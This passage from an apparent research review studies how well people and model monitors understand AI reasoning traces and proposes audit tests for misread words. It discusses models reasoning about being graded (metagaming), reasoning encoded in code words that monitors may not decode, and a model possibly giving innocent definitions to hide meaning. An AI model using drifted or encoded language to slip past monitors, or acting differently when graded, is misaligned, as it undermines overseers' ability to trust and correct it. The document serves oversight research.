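A monitor from the same model family might do better. If the two models inherited a habit from the same earlier model, the monitor may associate "watchers" with grading because it uses the word that way itself. Models can sometimes describe their own unusual vocabulary, as Gemma did with "lack". But Gemma's suggestions were not always reliable, and Sullivan and Koller's results suggest a shared origin may not be enough.

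METR and OpenAI have both used OpenAI models to read the traces of other OpenAI models, but this alone doesn't show that monitors interpret models from their own family better. The tests of word senses can't settle the question either, because they use meanings that people share. A direct comparison would give monitors from the same family and from other families the same passages, using words whose special meanings researchers had already worked out from the model's behaviour. It would also include passages where those words have their ordinary meanings. Otherwise, a monitor that always interpreted the words as references to grading would appear the most accurate.

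## How well people and model judges interpret reasoning traces

Both people and model judges have done poorly in early tests of how well they interpret real reasoning traces. But most of these tests measure whether readers can tell what a sentence does in a model's reasoning, not whether they understand its words. A reader can understand every word and still misjudge what the sentence does, so the results are only indirect evidence about false comprehension.

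### Which earlier sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. All answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions about traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved grade-school maths problems. Each question marked one sentence of a trace as the target. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the target.

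To make the answer key, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off the usual randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less to mean that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more to mean that it hadn't. They ignored ratings in between. When they checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand, they found no mistakes. Each question combined one sentence that had influenced the target with three that had not.

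In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence that restates the whole problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

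As a hint, participants saw how the model's new sentence began once the influential candidate was gone: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without C, the model wrote another sentence about how to begin. It could do without B, probably because it could still read the distance in the problem itself.

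Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. They spent about 52 seconds on each question and could earn a bonus for a high score, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. People with a technical background scored 28% and the others 30%. Education, experience with AI and how well people expected to do didn't predict their scores either. However, luck alone would give scores on a 50-question test a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the actual figure was 8.6, so there was little variation beyond luck for these factors to predict.

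Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen figure is below chance, so something in those traces drew readers towards the wrong sentences, much as the everyday sense of "significant" drew survey respondents to the wrong definition. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a different selection might have produced a smaller gap.

Agreement among participants was a weak sign that their answer was right. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was right on only 10 (40%). Random guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time.

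Some of the popular wrong answers were reasonable. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence contains the calculation of Charleston's sheep as four times Seattle's 20. Most readers chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence changed nothing, because the one just before the target repeats the same fact. The influential sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep." In a problem about the price of glasses, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the influential sentence was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Readers probably could not have identified that sentence from the text alone.

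Levy and colleagues conclude that people and models use the same text in very different ways. The test may exaggerate the difference, because it covers only the next sentence. A model that no longer writes "Each sprint is 60 meters" at one point may write it a sentence later and reach the same total. The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them, which left few sentences that could have affected the answer.

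The researchers didn't ask participants how sure they were of each answer, so the number of confident errors is unknown. An auditor could also misread "significant" and still pass this test, or fail it for other reasons.

### How much a step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. They stopped a trace before a step and had the model continue from there 50 times, counting how often it reached the same final answer as the original trace. Then they did the same from just after the step. If *s* is the text so far and *a* is the new step, the step's "advantage" is

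A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it.

Two steps from a trace on a geometry problem show that a step's effect on the final answer can be hard to see in the text. One step mentions a possible error in the problem setup, and the other mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both read like routine self-checks. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second led to a sign error in the point's position and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

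A step can be necessary to an argument and still score zero on advantage. If a model would have worked out the same intermediate result in all 50 continuations, writing it down doesn't change the odds. An auditor who calls such a step essential is still right about the logic.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Their main test used traces from a small Qwen model solving maths problems, and only about 2% of the steps in those traces were consequential. Four Qwen models, including the one that wrote the traces, acted as judges. Each judge saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage.

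The researchers ranked the steps by each judge's estimates and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that are selected. The area is roughly the average precision as the selection grows to include lower-ranked steps. A random ranking scores about 0.02, which is the share of steps that are consequential. A perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the answer key is based on samples of 50 and contains some noise. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling of about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the rest.

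| Who ranked the steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 |
| Smallest judge | 0.021 |
| Best judge | 0.065 |
| Models trained for the task, on responses with a correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Models trained for the task, on responses with a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 |

On problems from a separate competition, the best judge scored 0.080. Bigger judges did better, and none had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the leading models might do better still. But size made little difference among the models trained for the task. Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little information about which steps mattered.

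The trained models' better results on wrong answers may partly reflect a shortcut, because the consequential step in those responses was often the one that announced the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Correct responses are more worrying for an auditor. Even among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, only 8% to 16% were consequential.

In another experiment, the same small Qwen model read 100 online posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. When the researchers added a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The share of responses in which at least one reasoning step had much effect on the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. Someone reading these traces would see the model weigh intentions and consequences, and might overestimate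 how much any one step affected the verdict. That mistake would be about faithfulness rather than the meaning of a word.

A trace can also use the wrong quantity without any visible error. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used artificial maths problems in which a program can look up what every symbol stands for. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of a small model's correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step didn't use the quantities it should have. For example, suppose a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a trace counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it still gets the right total, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

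### Feeling helped by a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closest to comparing how well readers think they understand a trace with how well they judge it. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the problem.

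| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| The answer and the reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The answer and an argument that it was right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

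In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted correct ones more often. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative, making people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. With 25 people in each group, most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

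The participants' ratings are more revealing. After each judgement, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages for the group that saw traces correspond to these counts:

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| It didn't help | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

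Readers were much more willing to accept an answer when they felt that the trace had helped, but they didn't judge answers any better. They accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they felt that it had helped, compared with 22% when they felt that it hadn't. The share of answers they judged correctly was 56% in the first case and 67% in the second.

The ratings don't prove that the feeling caused the errors. Participants gave them after deciding whether the answer was right, and someone who has just accepted an answer may be more likely to call its explanation helpful. No one checked what the participants thought the traces meant, so some may have misread a term, while others may have understood the whole trace and missed a mistake in the physics.

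Other studies have collected only ratings. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a study in which 100 people in four groups each read five questions with answers and one type of reasoning text. The questions were about facts, such as where someone worked while also holding another job. Participants rated statements about the text from 1 (lowest) to 5.

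| Type of text | "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Short traces generated by fixed rules | 4.56 | 2.31 |

People found the raw traces hard to read and were less sure they had understood them, which might make an auditor more careful. People found the summaries much easier to read, but Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether they had understood the summaries correctly.

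The researchers also trained small models on each type of text. Three of the four models they compared answered most accurately when trained on the raw traces, which readers had rated lowest. A developer who trains on whatever text works best may therefore get traces that people find harder to read.

*R2IF* (2026) used similar rating scales to evaluate a new way of training models to call software tools. Eight people rated how comprehensible the reasoning was, giving the new method 4.83 and the untrained model 3.15. The raters again didn't have to show what they had understood, so a high score could mean that the new traces were clearer or only that they felt clearer.

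*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in reasoning traces. Some began with the model's plan, others went to key assumptions or results, and one looked for places where the model repeated itself. Many found traces too long and repetitive, and struggled to connect a conclusion to its premises when the model had corrected itself. Participants also checked steps against a web search or their own knowledge. These checks can expose a false statement, but a reader who has misunderstood a word may look up the wrong claim.

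*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that highlighting parts of a trace can help people recognise correct answers but can also make wrong answers more persuasive.

### Misread words in traces

No published study appears to have measured how often people or models misread familiar words in reasoning traces, or how often they feel sure of a wrong reading. The evidence consists of individual cases that show the problem exists, such as the changing terms in OpenAI's models and METR's misreading of the agent name "PHASEONE".

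The change in models' language is hard to measure directly. Sullivan and Koller say they couldn't do so in their experiments because they would have needed to know everything people might write and how likely each version was. Instead, they measured how well other models could follow the traces, but this measure can't identify a misread word.

In one of the traces that Du and colleagues reproduce, the small Qwen model clearly misreads an online post. The poster mentions that his girlfriend thinks he is "NTA", which on that forum means "not the asshole", or not to blame. The model expanded it as "Never Too Agile", which it defined as a term for someone too eager to please, and then took the girlfriend's support as a sign that the poster was too pushy. The mistake involved an unfamiliar abbreviation rather than a familiar word, but the trace showed no sign of doubt. An auditor who didn't know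 the forum might have accepted the definition because it appeared to supply the meaning they lacked.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much familiar words can interfere when they have new meanings. The researchers renamed the actions and conditions in a well-known planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved between 5% and 47% of the puzzles, depending on the names. It did worst when the new names suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close", or belonged to another coherent subject, such as gardening. Philosophical terms and incoherent mixtures of words caused less trouble. When the new names were random strings of letters, the model recognised the original puzzle and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other names. Because the model was solving the puzzles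 itself, the result doesn't give an error rate for monitors that read another model's trace.

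## How to measure false comprehension in an audit

Researchers and developers already score reasoning traces for readability, but these scores don't measure how often overseers misread words. To find that out, an audit team needs to know which passages overseers claimed to understand and what they thought each passage meant.

### What legibility scores measure

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for a language model to grade a trace's legibility from 0 to 4. A trace scores 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the user's request, 2 if some parts make sense and others don't, and 4 if a typical person could follow all of it without help. The grade doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. In one example from the prompt, a model correctly works out that the longest side of a right triangle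 is 5, then changes its mind because of a made-up "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates 2.92. The trace gets full marks if the model's final answer is still 5.

A passage that uses a familiar word in an altered sense can also get a full legibility score. The earlier invented sentence about rounding the rates "so the aggregator accepts them" is easy to follow, even for a reader who doesn't realise that "aggregator" means whatever grades the model's work. A grader would lower the score only if it detected that the usual meaning was wrong. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how often graders report understanding, and a grader that misreads a passage without detecting the error will raise it.

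Emmons and colleagues checked their grader by damaging good traces. They encoded the text, rewrote it in a fictional language, switched languages every few words, or swapped words for nonsensical ones while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. Swapping words comes closest to semantic drift, but it produced nonsense, while the sentence about the aggregator still makes sense. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know all the ways real traces might become illegible, so their scores may be too optimistic.

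They then graded traces from five models on difficult questions, using only traces that led to a correct answer. They repeated the grading with a second model to check whether the first had graded its own traces more favourably.

| Model that wrote the traces | Legibility, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Legibility, graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% |
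| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% |

Changing the grader lowered Qwen's score by 3.7 points, more than the largest gap between any two models under the first grader. The lowest-scoring traces lost marks for being repetitive or convoluted.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose judged DeepSeek-R1 less favourably. Jose checked 14 models for nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, and R1 was among the models that often produced them. Illegibility increased with question difficulty. Emmons and colleagues may have missed some of it because they left out traces with wrong answers, although the two studies also defined illegibility differently. In both studies, the grader was searching for text that looks wrong.

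Two other recent measures also don't check what the judging models think a trace means. *CLORE* (2026) averages three models' estimates of how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, where illegible text includes corrupted passages and steps that nobody could interpret. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has a model judge which of two mathematical traces a person could better "follow and fully understand".

Legibility scores can still detect some effects of training. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) applies Emmons and colleagues' prompt to models trained in different ways. Rewarding only correct answers lowered average legibility by 2.1 points, while training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. But a model could start using "aggregator" to mean its grader without changing the score.

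Davies and Bearman want developers to publish an average legibility score for each type of task. They leave the choice of method to the developer, partly so that the measurements can improve and partly to make the scores harder to game. But as the conflicting results for R1 show, nobody could compare two developers' scores without knowing the grader, the prompt and the tasks. Davies and Bearman also propose disclosing the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor fails to catch. A misread word would raise that figure if it made the monitor miss something harmful, but readers couldn't tell from the figure that a misreading was the cause.

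### Tests that use another model as the reader

Roytburg and Sridhar scored each trace by giving two small models increasingly long portions of it and averaging their accuracy at finishing the task. A small model could score well by copying an answer that appears early, so they repeated the analysis with only the text before the correct answer. The ranking of the 12 models that wrote the traces stayed similar.

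On mathematics problems, this measure predicted how reliable a small monitor's alarms would be. When the researchers inserted errors into traces, the monitor raised fewer unjustified alarms about models that scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For errors the models made themselves, the correlation was 0.87. On graduate-level science questions, the positive relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the traces. They suggest that checking those traces took factual knowledge that the small monitors lacked. An auditor who has never learned the technical sense of "biased" has a similar problem, because a trace can set out every step without defining the word.

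Sullivan and Koller used a stricter version of this idea. Their readers, also small models, saw part of a trace without the question and had to predict the answer the trace was leading to, even if that answer was wrong. Withholding the question stops a reader from solving the problem without using the trace.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the reader understood the words. In the researchers' example, Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. A reader who took "notebooks" to mean laptops would still predict the correct total of $16.

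### A proposal for a direct test

An audit team could measure false comprehension by recording whether a reader claims to understand a passage, asking what it means, and comparing the answer with a key. The proposed procedure below combines methods that researchers have used separately, and it needs a trial on real traces before anyone relies on its results.

The team first samples passages and chooses one word in each to test. Some should be suspicious words, such as technical terms and words that are far more common in the traces than in human text. The rest should come from other passages chosen at random, because comparing word frequencies won't find a common word whose meaning has changed.

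The team should report results for passages with suspicious words separately from results for the others. Suppose passages with suspicious words make up 2% of all passages, and a reader falsely claims to understand 50% of them and 10% of the others. The overall rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 10% = 10.8%, while a simple average of the two rates would give 30%.

Before anyone takes the test, the team writes down what each word means in its passage. Two specialists can independently define the terms from their field. For a label that an agent made up, the team looks for a definition in the task instructions or the agent's messages. If the model has gradually given a word a new meaning, finding that meaning takes much more work, as described at the end of this section.

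The reader then works through the passages as in an ordinary audit, with the same amount of surrounding text, and marks each one as clear enough to act on or unclear. The team shouldn't highlight the chosen words or mention that the test is about vocabulary, since a warning would make the reader more suspicious. It should collect these marks before asking for any explanation, because people often become less confident when they try to explain something. A model monitor can take the same test with its usual instructions. If it doesn't flag a passage as unclear, the team counts that as a claim to understand the passage, and only then asks what the passage means.

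An auditor can check how a reader understood a term by having them restate the passage without using any form of it. Otherwise, the reader could turn "the estimator is biased" into "the agent's estimate has a bias" without showing which sense of "biased" they had in mind.

Another method is to ask what would happen if something changed. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people who write software with AI agents, tests understanding by asking what a piece of code is for and what a change to it would do. For the clinic trace, the team could ask whether the agent would still have called the effect significant if it had found the same percentages among only 5,000 bookings. Someone who thinks "significant" means "large" would probably say yes, since the difference is the same size, while someone who knows the statistical sense would say no.

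The team also needs to check that nobody can answer the questions without reading the passages. For *(Im)Paired Programming*, two students tried 12 questions without seeing the code and got 38% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the questions don't give away their answers, but two people and 12 questions can't rule out a slight hint in the wording. With only two options, a reader who guesses will also be right about half the time, so the written restatements are better evidence.

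Graders compare each answer with the key. They shouldn't know whether the reader claimed to understand the passage, or whether the reader was a person or a model. A grader who knows a reader was confident might accept a vague answer. Two people should grade each answer to catch mistakes. If graders wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, a reader who understood everything will appear to have misread 5% of the passages.

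The test also needs plain-language controls, in which the intended meaning replaces the chosen word. For example, "the estimator is biased" becomes "the estimator is off target on average". A reader who gets the plain version wrong must be having trouble with something other than the word. Each reader should see only one version of a passage, and the new wording mustn't give away the answer.

Developers have published some material that looks suitable for these controls. Davies and Bearman point out that in an October 2026 report on misbehaviour, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original reasoning. But an interpretation can be a misreading, so a team would have to check it before using it as a control.

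*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) gives another reason to include a comparison. Nobody can observe comprehension directly, and the paper argues that asking which of two pieces of code is easier to understand makes more sense than scoring each one. Likewise, the difference between a reader's results on the original and plain passages should be more informative than either result alone.

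Some passages in the audit should use the tested word in its everyday sense. Otherwise, a reader who assumes that "significant" always means "statistically significant" would seem to understand the word perfectly.

### A worked example

In this invented result, one reader took the test on 200 passages, each with a different chosen word.

| | Meaning right | Meaning wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
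| Claimed to understand | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Didn't claim to understand | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

This reader claimed to understand 170 of the 200 passages, so a legibility score based on whether the reader could follow each one would be 85%. But the reader had the meaning right in only 130 of those 170, which is 65% of all 200 passages.

The 40 passages in the false comprehension cell produce different percentages depending on what the team wants to know.

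| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When the reader claims to understand a passage, how often is the meaning wrong? | 40 ÷ 170 | 23.5% |
| When the reader has the meaning wrong, how often do they fail to notice? | 40 ÷ 64 | 62.5% |
| How far does the reader's confidence exceed their accuracy? | 170 ÷ 200 − 136 ÷ 200 | 17 percentage points |

Someone who receives the reader's audit report needs the first figure to judge how far to trust a passage that the reader marked as clear. The second figure shows whether the team can rely on readers to flag their own mistakes. Here the team can't, because a second auditor who checked only the passages marked as unclear would miss 40 of the 64 errors.

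The first two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a very cautious reader gets the same number of meanings right but claims to understand only 20 passages, 5 of them wrongly. The share of false claims is 25%, about the same as before, but only 5 of the 64 errors, or 8%, go unnoticed. This reader is safer, but also slower because they raise questions about 180 passages, including 121 they had understood correctly.

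The third figure, the reader's overconfidence, is the number of false claims minus the number of passages the reader understood without claiming to, divided by the total: (40 − 6) ÷ 200. This figure can hide false comprehension because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A reader who made 40 false claims but also understood 40 passages without claiming to would have an overconfidence of zero, so the team would also need a measure of relative accuracy.

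All of these figures come from a sample. If *p* is the share of false claims, *n* is the number of claims and *z* is 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 40/170 and *n* = 170, the interval runs from about 18% to 30%. If the team repeated the whole test many times with new passages, about 95% of the intervals would contain the reader's true rate. The 62.5% is calculated from only 64 errors, so its interval is wider, from about 50% to 73%.

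Suppose similar readers take the plain-language version, claim to understand 180 of the 200 passages and are wrong about 18 of those 180, or 10%. The wording would then account for roughly 13 or 14 of the 23.5 percentage points. The rest would come from hard arguments, careless reading or grading mistakes, which a glossary wouldn't fix.

The team should also record what each misreading would have led the reader to do, because wrongly approved steps would be worse than the same number of false alarms.

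### Why repeated uses of one word widen the interval

The interval of 18% to 30% is valid only if each passage provides separate information about the reader, which is not the case if the same few words keep recurring. A reader who thinks "significant" means "large" will probably misread it in all five passages where it appears, so the team learns little from the other four after seeing the first.

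Suppose the 170 passages that the reader claimed to understand contain only 34 different words, each appearing five times. Statisticians estimate how many independent passages such a sample is worth with

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of uses per word and *r* is how strongly the results for the same word resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always identical).

| Similarity between uses of the same word (*r*) | Equivalent number of independent passages | 95% interval for the share of false claims |
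|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 18% to 30% |
| 0.5 | 57 | 14% to 36% |
| 1 | 34 | 12% to 40% |

In the last row, all 40 false claims come from 8 misread words. The estimate is still 23.5%, but it is based on only 34 words, so testing a new word is usually more informative than testing another use of one already tested. The team should still include a few repeated words, because a model may use "aggregator" for its grader in one passage and for an ordinary program in the next.

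In a real sample, some words will appear more often than others. The team can then estimate the interval by drawing words at random, with replacement, and keeping all the passages for each word drawn. It recalculates the share of false claims in those passages, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Errors can also cluster by reader. If ten people each read 20 passages, one careless person could account for many of the errors. A team that tests a single model monitor learns only about that monitor, however many passages it uses. Running the same monitor on the same passages again would show how much its answers vary, but not how another monitor would read them.

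### An answer key for a word that only the model uses

The hardest words to test are those that no textbook, specialist or message defines. Even people who study the same traces closely can disagree about what these words mean. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines transcripts in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found metagaming and questions their interpretation. An answer key based on one investigator's impression would therefore only measure how often readers agree with that investigator.

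The audit team can test its definition of a word by comparing how the model uses the word in different situations. If "aggregator" means a program that combines figures, it should rarely appear in tasks with no figures to combine. If it means whatever grades the model, it should appear in those tasks too, and perhaps less often when the model has good reason to believe nobody will grade it. The team should write down such predictions using half of the passages, then test them on the other half. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the definition to fit every example.

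The comparison works best when the tasks have little in common. The OpenAI research on metagaming found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. If one meaning explains a word's use in all three, it is less likely to depend on the subject of a particular task. However, this method shows only a word's usual meaning. If "aggregator" refers to the grader in 80% of passages, a key that lists only that meaning would be wrong for the other 20%.

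A substitution test can provide evidence about a single passage. In one such test, Hewitt and colleagues replaced invented words with synonyms Gemma had suggested and measured how much of the original word's effect each synonym reproduced. For the word that produced single-sentence replies, "statement" reproduced 86% of the effect, "declaration" 51% and "record" none.

An audit team could test what "aggregator" means in a trace by replacing it with "grader" in one copy and "program that combines the figures" in another, then having the model continue from each copy 50 times. If the model behaved as before with "grader" but differently with the other phrase, that would be evidence that "aggregator" meant "grader".

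The result may be inconclusive, because the model may not be relying on that sentence. In tests, removing a sentence often makes no difference, and both replacements would then seem to fit. A word can also affect a model in a way that doesn't match its meaning to people, as "lack" did. An outside auditor may not have the access needed to edit a model's trace and have it continue.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer a way to measure whether a model depends on the exact wording of its trace. If the model gives its answer with probability *p*₀ after the original trace and *p*₁ after a paraphrase, their score is

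(ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀) ÷ −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₀)

A score near 0 means the paraphrase made little difference, and a score near −1 means the model almost never gives the same answer afterwards. For example, a fall in probability from 90% to 10% would give a score of −0.91. A fall from 90% to 85% would give −0.21, so a team should look at the probabilities as well as the score. Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison but remove the whole trace. If the model gives the same answer without its trace, a team can't learn much from a substitution test on that trace.

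A general paraphrase can show that the wording matters, but not what the words mean. A team can use the same research to practise on words whose meanings are known. Liu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning in a code. For a puzzle about finding the largest island on a grid, sea creatures stood for digits, from "plankton" for 0 to "kraken" for 9, and "reef" meant "island". For date calculations, words such as "sun" and "moon" stood for digits. Investigators could study these traces without the codebook and count the meanings they recovered.

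This would be easier than interpreting real semantic drift, because each code word has one fixed meaning and a number called "salmon" is obviously strange. A more realistic exercise would use a model trained to write "average" whenever it calculates a median. Its sentences would look normal, but the researchers would still know what the word meant.

The team could also ask the model what it meant. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, long descriptions worked better than single-word synonyms. The invented words produced 92% of the intended effect on average, compared with 25% for Gemma's first synonym, 39% for its best one, and 83% for longer descriptions. However, Gemini wrote those descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a 12-question survey.

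One of those descriptions, for the invented word that made Gemma overuse "like", produced only 32% of the intended effect. The researchers suspect that Gemini may have noticed how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than learning it from what Gemma wrote about the word. Even a partly successful definition may therefore come from the model's behaviour and not from its account of what a word means.

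A definition given after an audit is even weaker evidence. The model would be writing for a user, probably in ordinary English, and could give the dictionary meaning of "aggregator" even if the word meant something else in the trace. If developers have trained the model further since it wrote the trace, its use of the word may also have changed. A model trying to hide something would also have a reason to give an innocent definition. The team can still test the model's definition alongside other possible meanings, by substitution and by comparing contexts.

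The team won't be able to settle what some words mean, and some may have no stable meaning. A reader who marks such a passage as unclear has made no mistake. The team should report these passages separately, because leaving them out could make the reader look better than they are. Suppose the team sampled 220 passages and the reader claimed to understand 190 of them. If 40 of those claims were false and the team couldn't agree on a key for another 20, the share of false claims would be between 21% (40 ÷ 190) and 32% (60 ÷ 190), before allowing for sampling error.

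## What reduces false comprehension

An audit team that finds a high rate of false comprehension can train its readers, change the text they read, add more readers or change how the model writes. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on misread words in reasoning traces. The evidence comes mostly from studies of students, patients and model judges, so before relying on a remedy, a team should run the test from the previous section with and without it.

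### Summaries and explanations

Writing a summary can show readers which texts they haven't understood, if they wait before writing it. In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (Thiede and Anderson, 2003), college students read several texts, rated their understanding of each and took a test on each. Before the ratings, some students summarised each text right after reading it, others summarised the texts only after reading them all, and the rest wrote no summaries. The ratings of students who waited matched their test scores far more closely than those of the other two groups, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 in the two experiments, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for students who wrote no summaries.

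In *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, Anderson and Thiede again found that only delayed summaries helped. They attribute this to readers judging their comprehension more by the gist of a text after a delay. Immediately after reading, people can write a summary from details they still remember, even if they haven't understood how those details fit together.

Researchers have since pooled the results of 17 publications on this and similar techniques, covering 2,236 participants. On average, the techniques raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.41. If these figures are gammas, a reader comparing two texts would correctly pick the one they understood better about 70% of the time, up from 57%. The table gives some of the pooled effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

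| Technique | Effect on accuracy of self-judgement | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising after a delay | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77) | −0.17 (−0.39 to 0.05) |
| Listing keywords after a delay | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.27) |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | 0.34 (−0.20 to 0.89) | 0.37 (−0.09 to 0.82) |
| Rereading | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.61) | 0.18 (−0.06 to 0.42) |
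| Expecting questions that require deeper understanding | 0.84 (0.40 to 1.27) | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) |

None of these five techniques clearly improved comprehension itself. An auditor who writes delayed summaries may know better which passages to recheck, but gains little without rechecking them. The result for self-explanation is especially uncertain because it combines two experiments with opposite outcomes. Reading and explaining at the same time may have overloaded the students in the experiment where self-explanation failed.

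The largest effect came from telling students that the test would require them to draw inferences and showing them sample questions. An audit team could do the same by telling auditors that they will have to say what follows from each passage. This takes almost no extra time, but only three experiments support the method.

Asking readers to rate their understanding after a delay, without also asking for a summary, may not be enough. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, found that such ratings didn't improve comprehension a week later among 210 participants.

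Auditors could also write out an explanation before giving a verdict. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth found that explaining often lowers people's confidence, but the drop may be too small. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, students still overestimated their understanding after explaining a topic, by 0.64 standard deviations if they wrote the explanation and 0.50 if they spoke it.

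An auditor can do all these exercises and still confidently misread a term. One who thinks "biased" means "unfair" can write a fluent explanation of the agent's misconduct, and finding it easy to write may make them more confident. The explanation is probably most useful to a second reader, who can see from it which sense the auditor had in mind.

### Teaching both senses of a word

An ordinary course may not be enough to teach a word's technical sense. In statistics, a "parameter" is a number that describes a whole population. Kaplan and Rogness report that after a statistics course, a third of students still gave an everyday definition of the word when asked for the statistical one.

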